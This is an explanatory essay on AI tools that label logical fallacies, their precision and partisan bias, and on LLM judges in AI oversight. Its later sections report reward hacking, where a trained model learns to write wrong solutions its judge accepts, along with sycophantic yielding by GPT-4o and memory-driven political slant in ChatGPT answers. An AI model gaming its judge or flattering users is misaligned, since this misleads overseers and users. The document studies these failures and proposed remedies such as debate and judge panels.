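DISPUTool 3.0, a web application by Goffredo and colleagues, lets a user paste in text from a political debate. A trained classifier uses the words, their grammatical roles and the way claims and premises support or attack each other to mark any passage that fits one of six fallacy types. Llama 3 8B, a small language model, then uses the marked passage and its label to write a replacement.

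The classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.74 on the presidential debates from 1960 to 2020. For the rewriting, 17 volunteers rated 15 repaired arguments from several models on a scale from 1 to 5. The repairs averaged 4.0 for relevance, 4.2 for suitability and 3.8 for cogency. Goffredo and colleagues didn't test whether the tool helps readers judge a debate.

An ordinary chatbot is unlikely to be as accurate on the same debates. In *ArgBench* (2026), general language models scored between 0.03 and 0.13 on fallacy detection in this collection, although most did well at detecting *ad hominem* attacks in another dataset. Some models reached their output limit before answering, which may partly explain the low scores. DISPUTool's classifier also had the advantage of being trained on labels from the same collection, so it may have learned what those annotators count as a fallacy.

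The rewriting can change what a politician argued. In one example, a candidate says that people have said "very divisive, dark things" about Muslims. The tool labels this an appeal to emotion and rewrites it as "Numerous statements about Muslims have caused division and concern." This replaces the candidate's condemnation of the remarks with a description of their effect. Some of the 747 repairs that the researchers prepared to train Llama also remove evidence. One speaker, arguing that something is "not choice", mentions people who married because of convention. In the repaired version, these people only "had issues for years". If a detector wrongly flagged one side more often, the rewriting would also weaken more of that side's arguments.

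None of the 747 repairs covers a personal attack, a false cause or a slippery slope, although the classifier has a label for each. Goffredo and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting may not work for fallacy types outside the training set.

### A tutor that asks questions

*Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents LFTutor, a chatbot that discusses a fallacious passage with a student who thinks it is sound. LFTutor uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's division of an argument into a claim, the grounds for it, and a warrant, which is the assumption that connects the two. In one example, the claim is that a candidate is unsuitable, and the grounds are that his friend was involved in scandals. The warrant, that a friend's scandals reflect on the candidate, is the part that needs support.

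LFTutor handles each reply in four steps:

1. It checks whether the student has raised a new disagreement. If the student is repeating an old argument, it asks for a new one.
2. It works out whether the student wants an explanation, has given no evidence, has left out the warrant, or has made a complete but flawed argument.
3. It chooses one response: explain the flaw, ask for evidence, challenge the assumption, or refute the argument.
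4. Another language model checks that the reply follows the chosen strategy, and LFTutor rewrites the reply if it doesn't.

Shi and colleagues compared LFTutor with plain GPT-4o and with GPT-4o instructed to avoid common tutoring mistakes. GPT-4o also played the students in 1,000 conversations per tutor, and another model, QwQ-32B, judged the results.

| Share of conversations in which the tutor... | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with warnings | LFTutor |
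|---|---|---|---|
| kept its position | 8.7% | 48.1% | 87.9% |
| asked for evidence | 11.1% | 95.7% | 96.1% |
| stayed on the topic | 69.3% | 74.0% | 84.6% |
| guided the student actively | 4.4% | 41.5% | 43.6% |
| Average of all eight measures | about 32% | 61.5% | 84.5% |

Twenty people then debated both LFTutor and plain GPT-4o. They rated LFTutor significantly better on eight of nine measures, including helpfulness (4.15 compared with 3.35 out of 5). Shi and colleagues didn't test whether the participants became better at spotting fallacies.

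The first row of the table matters most for political arguments. Plain GPT-4o nearly always gave way, so a partisan who disputed one of its fallacy labels would probably have won, whether or not the label was right. A tutor that holds its position avoids this problem, but it would defend a wrong label just as firmly. For the human study, Shi and colleagues chose two debate passages that participants had voted logically valid. Those participants may have missed a fallacy, or the dataset's annotators may have seen one that wasn't there. LFTutor isn't designed to check which, because it assumes the passage is flawed.

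### How far to trust a single flag

Suppose that 20% of the arguments a reader sees are fallacious, and that a tool catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 25% of the sound ones. The tool's precision, or the share of its flags that are correct, follows from these figures:

precision = (base rate × share of fallacies caught) / flag rate

Out of 1,000 arguments, the tool correctly flags 160 of the 200 fallacious ones and wrongly flags 200 of the 800 sound ones. Its precision is 160/360, or 44%, so a reader who believed every flag would be wrong about more than half of them.

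The assumed false-positive rate is realistic. In the test by Singh and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 24% of ordinary comments and 38% of matched sound arguments. The system that did best on ordinary text in the Touché competition wrongly flagged fewer sound arguments, but still only 53% of its flags would be correct if 20% of arguments were fallacious. That share falls when fallacies are rarer. Annotators found fallacies in about a tenth of the sentences from the 2024 presidential debates, and at that rate about 26% of the example tool's flags would be correct.

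A missing flag is more informative. The tool passes 640 of the 1,000 arguments, and only 40 of those (6%) are fallacious.

Now suppose that the tool wrongly flags 30% of side B's sound arguments, but still 25% of side A's.

| Per 1,000 arguments | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Fallacious arguments | 200 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 240 |
| All flags | 360 | 400 |
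| Flags that are correct | 44% | 40% |

Someone who read 50 arguments from each side would see about 18 flags on A and 20 on B, and would probably not notice anything odd. A newspaper that ran the tool on thousands of speeches could report that B commits 11% more fallacies than A, even though both sides argue equally well. DISPUTool similarly lets users compare the number and type of fallacies by each candidate in a debate. Those counts come from human annotators, so they depend on how evenhanded the annotators were.

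Readers can't tell from an accuracy figure that a tool has low precision. The tool in the example is right about 76% of side A's arguments, because it correctly leaves 600 sound ones unflagged. In *Iffy-Or-Not*, Lim, Kim and Perrault (2025) describe a browser extension that highlights fallacies in online discussions and suggests searches and questions about them. They told users that its fallacy detection was 84% accurate. In a study with 18 people, participants made an average of 4.1 searches per task with the extension and 2.9 without it.

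Three of the 18 participants also said they had treated flagged content as false, though content can be true even when the flag is right. Another worried that readers would assume anything not highlighted was accurate.

### When each side gets its own answer

Two people who disagree about politics might use a chatbot to settle whether an argument is fallacious. This only works if the chatbot gives them both the same answer. ChatGPT may give them different answers because its memory feature tailors responses to each user's past conversations.

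Researchers at Princeton University tested ChatGPT's memory feature in the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension submitted election questions to ChatGPT through each user's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local news and whom to vote for. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

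With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The researchers hadn't told ChatGPT anything about the users' politics, though it may have inferred them from earlier conversations.

The slant was rarely obvious. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote, both with memory on. The sources and tone hardly changed, so the researchers think the difference came from what the answers emphasised. Individual answers could change much more than the average. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off, but with memory on the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. Some of that change could be chance, because ChatGPT's answers vary even with the same settings.

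The audit didn't test fallacy labels. If the labels shifted in the same way, a shift this small would mostly affect borderline cases, but many informal fallacies are borderline. A Democrat and a Republican could ask about the same slippery-slope argument and each get the verdict that suits them. Both would think they had neutral support for their view, so consulting the model would make their disagreement harder to settle.

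The Princeton researchers call the analysis preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a repost from 18 November, has the same figures and warning.

### Safer ways to ask

A user can do several things to make a fallacy label more trustworthy, but the evidence for them is uneven.

One precaution is to hide the author's identity from the model. Some models rate an argument differently depending on its stated source, others don't, and a user can't easily tell which kind is answering. Telling the model to ignore the author's party may not be enough, an experiment on race and gender suggests. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested two models on 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve someone's loan. It varied the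 person's race and gender, then measured how far each answer was from the model's answer when the text mentioned neither.

| Instruction to the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a redacted version, in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

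*Average distance from the blind answer, in log-odds. Lower is better.*

The instructions reduced some of the model's average preferences for particular groups, but they moved its individual answers further from those it gave without the group information. Redacting the question didn't help if the model had already seen the original. Putting the redacted question to a fresh copy of the model and showing the first copy the answer did work, because the first copy usually adopted it. For a political argument, this suggests removing names and parties before pasting the text into a new conversation with memory off. Christian and Mazor tested this kind of blinding on other decisions, but nobody seems to have tested it on fallacy labels. Blinding also has limits, because a famous politician may be recognizable from the wording and some arguments depend on the speaker's credibility.

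Another safeguard is to swap the sides and ask again. Christian and Mazor did this with 60 everyday disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about cleaning. The model read both people's accounts, and the researchers switched which account belonged to the user. GPT-4.1 favoured the user on average but the other person in a minority of disputes. Swapping therefore revealed biases in individual disputes that an average would have hidden. GPT-4.1 became biased against the user when it was told not to favour them.

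A user can test a model's verdict on a political argument by swapping the party named in it and submitting both versions a few times in separate conversations. If the verdict changes with the party, the user should ignore it, though a verdict that stays the same can still be wrong. Researchers have shown that swaps can detect bias, but not that readers who use them reach better judgements.

It may also help to ask the scheme's critical questions, such as whether a cited source is an expert in the field, before requesting a label. Jeong, Jang and Park (2025) tested a similar approach in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*. Their system turns possible counterarguments, explanations and goals into queries about the argument's validity, then ranks the queries by confidence before choosing a label. Across datasets from five domains, this raised F1 by up to 0.60 for models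 without extra training. The queries weren't Walton's critical questions, so this is only indirect evidence for asking those questions first. The study also does not show whether the method makes labels more evenhanded.

*Critical Questions Generation* (2024) goes further and proposes that models produce critical questions instead of verdicts. This avoids wrong labels but leaves readers with the work of answering the questions. Critical questions also don't suit every fallacy. Papadopulos and colleagues point out that Walton's 60 or so schemes cover only a limited number of fallacies and don't match them one to one. According to Singh and colleagues, false dilemmas, for example, are hard to place in his catalogue.

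Finally, a user can require the model to quote the faulty step, so that a reader can check that the author wrote those words and that the conclusion depends on them. Otherwise, the reader may accept a general complaint that the argument is "emotional" or "one-sided". The model may still be wrong about a sentence it quotes accurately. Often the fault is in an unstated assumption, like the one about the candidate's friend, so the model should also state what it thinks the author is assuming. A charitable reader may find that the author didn't need that assumption. This advice is reasonable, but none of the studies described here tested it on its own.

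Users also need to word the request carefully, because switching from a typed prompt to a yes/no prompt changed which sound arguments models flagged as fallacious. Developers could spare users some of this work through consistency training, but its effect on fallacy labels is unknown.

### People are biased judges too

Readers who don't use a flawed tool usually rely on their own judgement, which is also partisan. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants in total. It found that liberals and conservatives both rated the same information more favourably when it supported their own political side, and to a similar degree.

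People's politics also affect how they judge the quality of arguments. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, reports on three experiments by Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann. Participants rated good and bad arguments about claims such as "Abortions should be legal in the U.S." They could tell good arguments from bad ones, but their agreement with the claim affected their ratings about three times as much as the argument's quality did. In the third experiment, some left-wing and right-wing arguments used essentially the same sentences in a different order to reach opposite conclusions. Participants on each side still preferred their own side's version. According to *When political ideology undermines logical reasoning*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, partisans also see fallacies in the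 other side's arguments that aren't there.

These results don't show that models are less biased than people, because the experiments on models used different arguments and scales from those on people. But a tool can be useful without being a better judge than its user, as long as the two make different mistakes. Suppose a reader overlooks 100 fallacies on their own side, and a tool catches 80% of fallacies whether or not the reader has noticed them. The tool would point out 80 of the 100 the reader missed. If it tended to miss the same fallacies as the reader, it might point out only 40 of them. In both cases, the reader would also have to reject the tool's incorrect flags.

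It is unclear how much people's mistakes overlap with models' mistakes. Participants in the study by Lim and colleagues said the extension drew their attention to things they had overlooked, and they also noticed unsupported statements that it missed. This suggests that the mistakes differ somewhat, but the evidence comes from interviews with 18 people, not a count of correct and incorrect judgements.

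Readers would probably gain most from using a model to check arguments they already agree with. They are likely to examine the other side's arguments closely anyway, and fallacy labels on those arguments may only confirm what they expected to find. The gain would be smaller for readers who share the model's political leaning, because the model would tend to flag fewer fallacies in the arguments they favor.

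## Models as judges in the oversight of AI

Developers use language models, called LLM judges in this role, to evaluate other models' answers during training. A wrong fallacy label from a judge can change how the trained model argues with all its users, whereas a wrong label on an opinion column misleads the people who read it. Nobody seems to have measured whether a judge's uneven fallacy labels make a trained model politically one-sided. The concern is based on how the training works and on experiments with related biases.

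### Training on a judge's scores

Phan and colleagues' consistency training used reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which trains a model using scores from an LLM judge. The method goes back to constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Anthropic's researchers wrote a set of principles, and a model used them to revise answers and to pick the better of two. Those picks replaced human ratings of harmfulness.

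Whenever a model judge scores reasoning, it also has to judge whether the reasoning is fallacious. Suppose a user asks whether a town should close its main street to cars, and one answer warns that nearby streets will fill with traffic. If the judge considers this warning a slippery slope, it gives the answer a lower score, and the model trained on those scores becomes less likely to give such warnings.

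A model can also learn to exploit its judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge's scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers eventually fell because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The researchers could see this only because the problems had known answers. Political arguments have no answer key, so a developer might see only the rising scores.

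### Debate

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. The judge can be a person or a weaker model. The hope is that exposing a falsehood is easier than defending one, so a judge who couldn't find the flaw alone can recognise it once a debater points it out.

In a debate, one side often accuses the other of a fallacy. For example, one debater cites a climatologist, the other calls this an appeal to authority, and the judge has to decide whether the accusation is fair. A judge that too readily labels arguments from expert opinion as fallacies, as several detectors did in the benchmark tests, would side with the accuser.

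Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that how well a judge does depends heavily on whether it checks such accusations. In their version, one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. Adding the critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models, mostly by making it accept fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge did much less checking of its own, relying on the critic's view instead of verifying it.

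Kenton and colleagues also trained a model through debate, with the same model playing both proposer and critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and each side's reward was its share of the votes. The judge stayed accurate for much longer than it had without a critic. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when trained on the correct answers. But in early trials with no word limit on critiques, the critic soon won on almost every problem, so the judge must have been rejecting many correct solutions.

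### How training magnifies a small difference

Suppose a system answers open questions about a policy, may argue for either side, and always gives a sound argument. An LLM judge awards 1 point if it accepts the argument and 0 if it labels it fallacious. The judge wrongly rejects 10% of side A's arguments and 14% of side B's, so arguing for A earns an average of 0.90 points and arguing for B earns 0.86. These figures are invented, but the gap is about as large as the party bias that Gubelmann and Karray measured in older models.

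If the system argues for A with probability p, then

expected reward = 0.90p + 0.86(1 − p) = 0.86 + 0.04p

This reward is highest when p is 1, so a system trained only on it would learn to argue for A almost every time, even though B's arguments are equally sound and the judge accepts 86% of them.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive an equation for how such a preference grows under idealised training. With two sides, it simplifies to

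rate of change of log(p / (1 − p)) = 2 × p(1 − p) × 0.04

The rate is positive whenever the system still argues for both sides, so A keeps gaining, though more slowly as the system tries B less often. Starting from an even split, A takes about eight times as long to reach 99% as to reach 90%. A gap of 0.01 would make the process four times slower but would not change the outcome.

Sinha and colleagues add that one outcome takes over even when the rewards are equal. Their equation doesn't show this, because the rate is zero when rewards are equal. Chance variation during training could still push the system towards one side, and an evenhanded judge would not correct this.

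Developers often add a penalty, called a KL penalty, for moving away from the model's original behaviour. According to a formula in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), the best policy under such a penalty multiplies each option's original probability by exp(reward / τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here τ is the strength of the penalty. For the two sides, this means

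new odds of A = original odds of A × exp(0.04 / τ)

| Penalty strength τ | Share of answers that argue for A |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60% |
| 0.04 | 73% |
| 0.02 | 88% |
| 0.01 | 98% |

*For a system that originally argued for each side half of the time.*

A strong penalty keeps the lean small but also limits how much the system can improve in other ways. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if the penalty is weak enough, any advantage in reward eventually dominates.

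The example also assumes that the system chooses its side. When a user asks for the case for B, every candidate answer argues for B, and an equal penalty on all of them doesn't change which one scores best. The reward in the example also depends only on the verdict on the argument. A modest bonus for presenting both sides could outweigh a difference of 0.04.

A less obvious assumption is that the system can't predict which arguments the judge will reject. If all the extra rejections fell on appeals to tradition, for instance, the system could argue for B in other ways and get as much reward as it does for A. The reward would then not favour A, but users would stop seeing a legitimate kind of argument for B.

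*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) concludes that, for sycophancy, training amplifies a lean in the reward but doesn't create one. An experiment by Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, comes closest to testing this for political argument. They turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria, including one for liberal argumentation and one for conservative argumentation. LLM judges scored candidate answers on the 89 criteria that mattered most for the experiments, and a weighted sum of the scores served as the reward.

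Gaebler and colleagues then raised the weight on conservative argumentation and lowered the weight on liberal argumentation by the same amount, or did the reverse. They trained the model on the candidate with the highest reward for each prompt. All three models shifted in the intended direction, even on political topics left out of the training. Across the settings, the shifts covered a range about as wide as the differences among existing models.

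This shows that a tilt in the reward carries over to a model's politics. But the tilt was deliberate, so the experiment can't show how much a small accidental one would affect them. The researchers also chose from a fixed set of answers, which puts less pressure on a model than long reinforcement learning does.

### Models that meet fallacious arguments

A judge can also be too lenient and accept a fallacious argument. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested for a similar failure with LoFa, a benchmark of 1,952 factual questions and 19,492 fallacious arguments for wrong answers. Language models wrote the arguments, which cover ten types of fallacy.

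In the test, the model first answers the question and continues only if its answer is right. The researchers then show it the false claim without any argument and drop the item if the model accepts the claim. Finally, they give it up to three fallacious arguments for the claim, and it answers the question again after each one. The score is the share of remaining items on which the model never switches to the wrong answer. Expressing uncertainty doesn't count as switching.

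The six models tested had average scores ranging from about 60% for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, to 89% for DeepSeek-V3, with GPT-4 at 84%. Within the Llama family, larger models scored higher. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score by 7 to 13 points for most types of fallacy.

Some of these failures may have come from models believing false evidence rather than from the fallacies, because the writing models also received invented facts to use. A comparison with equally long texts that contained the same facts but no fallacy would separate the two effects. A model that ignored every argument would score 100%, but a good judge has to resist bad arguments and still change its verdict for good ones.

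All six models are now old, and more recent judges appear to notice most faults of this kind. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the median 2026 LLM judge reacted correctly to 93% of responses that the researchers had deliberately broken to test for overlooked fallacies. That figure doesn't cover sound arguments that a judge wrongly rejects.

### Debate and judges with strong beliefs

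A judge's own beliefs might matter less when the judge hears both sides. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged whether a claim was true, discussed it with AI advisers over three rounds, and then judged it again. In the debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In the other sessions, a single copy argued for one answer, which was equally likely to be right or wrong.

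| Judges' prior beliefs | Before debate | After debate | Before one adviser | After one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

*Share of correct judgements, from 448 sessions of each kind.*

In the study by Rahman and colleagues, debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. The researchers write that mainstream judges benefited most, based on a comparison with advice from a single adviser. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after a single adviser, compared with 4.7 points for sceptical judges, a gap that could be due to chance. The gap arose because the single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. The equal gains from debate are more encouraging for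 evenhandedness, since they show that debate helped people on both sides of a politically charged dispute.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar benefit on ten less familiar scientific topics, such as supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, still only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, while a single adviser made no significant difference.

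Debate had mixed effects on LLM judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. When Carro and colleagues instructed Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, its accuracy was 13% before the debate and 8% after it. With a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93%. Debate seems to have strengthened whichever belief the model was given. But the model may just have been following its instructions, so debate might affect a lean from training differently.

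In Rahman and colleagues' study, by contrast, GPT-4o judged about as accurately as people did after debate (69.8%). Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when the researchers gave both it and the debaters the participants' backgrounds and beliefs.

Debate has weaknesses with human judges too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University found that rhetorical presentation can shift people's verdicts in AI debates, regardless of which side is right (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026).

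None of these experiments had judges label fallacies. They suggest that an opponent's reply can correct some of a judge's mistakes, but a developer can't assume it will correct an LLM judge's political lean.

### Checking and correcting the judge

One remedy is to replace the single judge with a panel of models from different developers. Suppose that three judges each wrongly reject 10% of A's sound arguments and 14% of B's, that their mistakes are independent, and that the majority decides. The panel would then wrongly reject 2.8% of A's sound arguments and 5.3% of B's. The gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2.5, but a system that maximises its reward would still favour A.

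Real judges' mistakes aren't independent, so the improvement would be smaller. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. This is a simple relative of judging an argument. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

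effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. It got 72.0% of the items right, and its best member alone got 71.8%. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above about 2.6 votes.

Models probably share political leanings. Hagendorff quotes Meta's statement that all leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models, which score answers during training, rank the opinions of different social groups in much the same order. A panel of models might therefore agree on an unfair verdict. The same problem affects models that grade other models for political bias.

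A better panel would combine judges with opposite leans. If one wrongly rejects 10% of A's arguments and 14% of B's, and another does the reverse, the average reward is 0.88 for both sides. A developer has to measure each judge's lean before building such a panel.

A party-swapped audit can do this if it is large enough. With 100 sound arguments per side, the judge in the worked example would wrongly reject about 10 of A's and 14 of B's, a difference that could easily be chance. A developer would need about 1,000 arguments per side for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, or somewhat fewer if the arguments come in closely matched pairs. The developer should also repeat the audit during training, using arguments the system has recently written. Kenton and colleagues' judge became less accurate as the trained model learned to exploit its weaknesses, so an early audit result may not hold later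 in training.

A party swap can miss a judge that is harsh on the kinds of argument one side uses most. The developer therefore also needs error rates for each side's real arguments, with separate figures for sound arguments that the judge rejects and fallacies that it accepts. Elasky and colleagues consider accepting a fallacy worse, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a sound argument only withholds a reward. That is reasonable when wrongful rejections are equally common on both sides. In the worked example, though, withheld rewards are the only reason the system abandons side B.

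Splitting the reward into visible criteria can also expose a problem. Gaebler and colleagues found that the reward they had derived from one model's preferences favoured sycophancy, although the constitution discourages it. After they penalised sycophancy, the trained models became much less sensitive to whether a user liked or disliked a text. But the weights show only how much each criterion counts, so they would not show whether the judge applied a criterion for fallacious reasoning more harshly to one political side.

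People can review the cases in which judges disagree or a party swap changes the verdict. This review won't catch a lean that all the judges share, because they will agree. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those. Reviewers should also see a random sample of unanimous verdicts. The reviewers should come from both political sides, since people tend to excuse their own side's arguments. Carro and colleagues' results offer some support for using several reviewers. When they combined people's votes, weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

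### Political and technical questions

Much of the work that researchers want AI judges to oversee isn't political. A judge's political lean would rarely affect its verdict on whether a proof is valid or a program contains a security flaw.

Over-flagging would still matter. Suppose a model reviewing a software change warns that an agent with permission to edit its own logs could hide later errors. The warning resembles a slippery slope, but it is sound if the agent could do this. A judge that dismissed such a sound warning as a fallacy would leave a real risk in place, and training on that verdict would make similar warnings less likely.

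Optimisation can magnify this kind of error too. If a judge wrongly rejects 40% of sound arguments from expert opinion and 20% of other sound arguments, the two kinds earn average rewards of 0.60 and 0.80. A system free to choose how it argues would learn to stop citing experts. Because the gap in rewards is larger, it would learn this five times as fast as the system in the earlier example learned to favour side A. The most important test for technical oversight therefore measures how often the judge rejects sound arguments of each scheme. A judge of research on vaccines or the climate would need both this test and the political ones.
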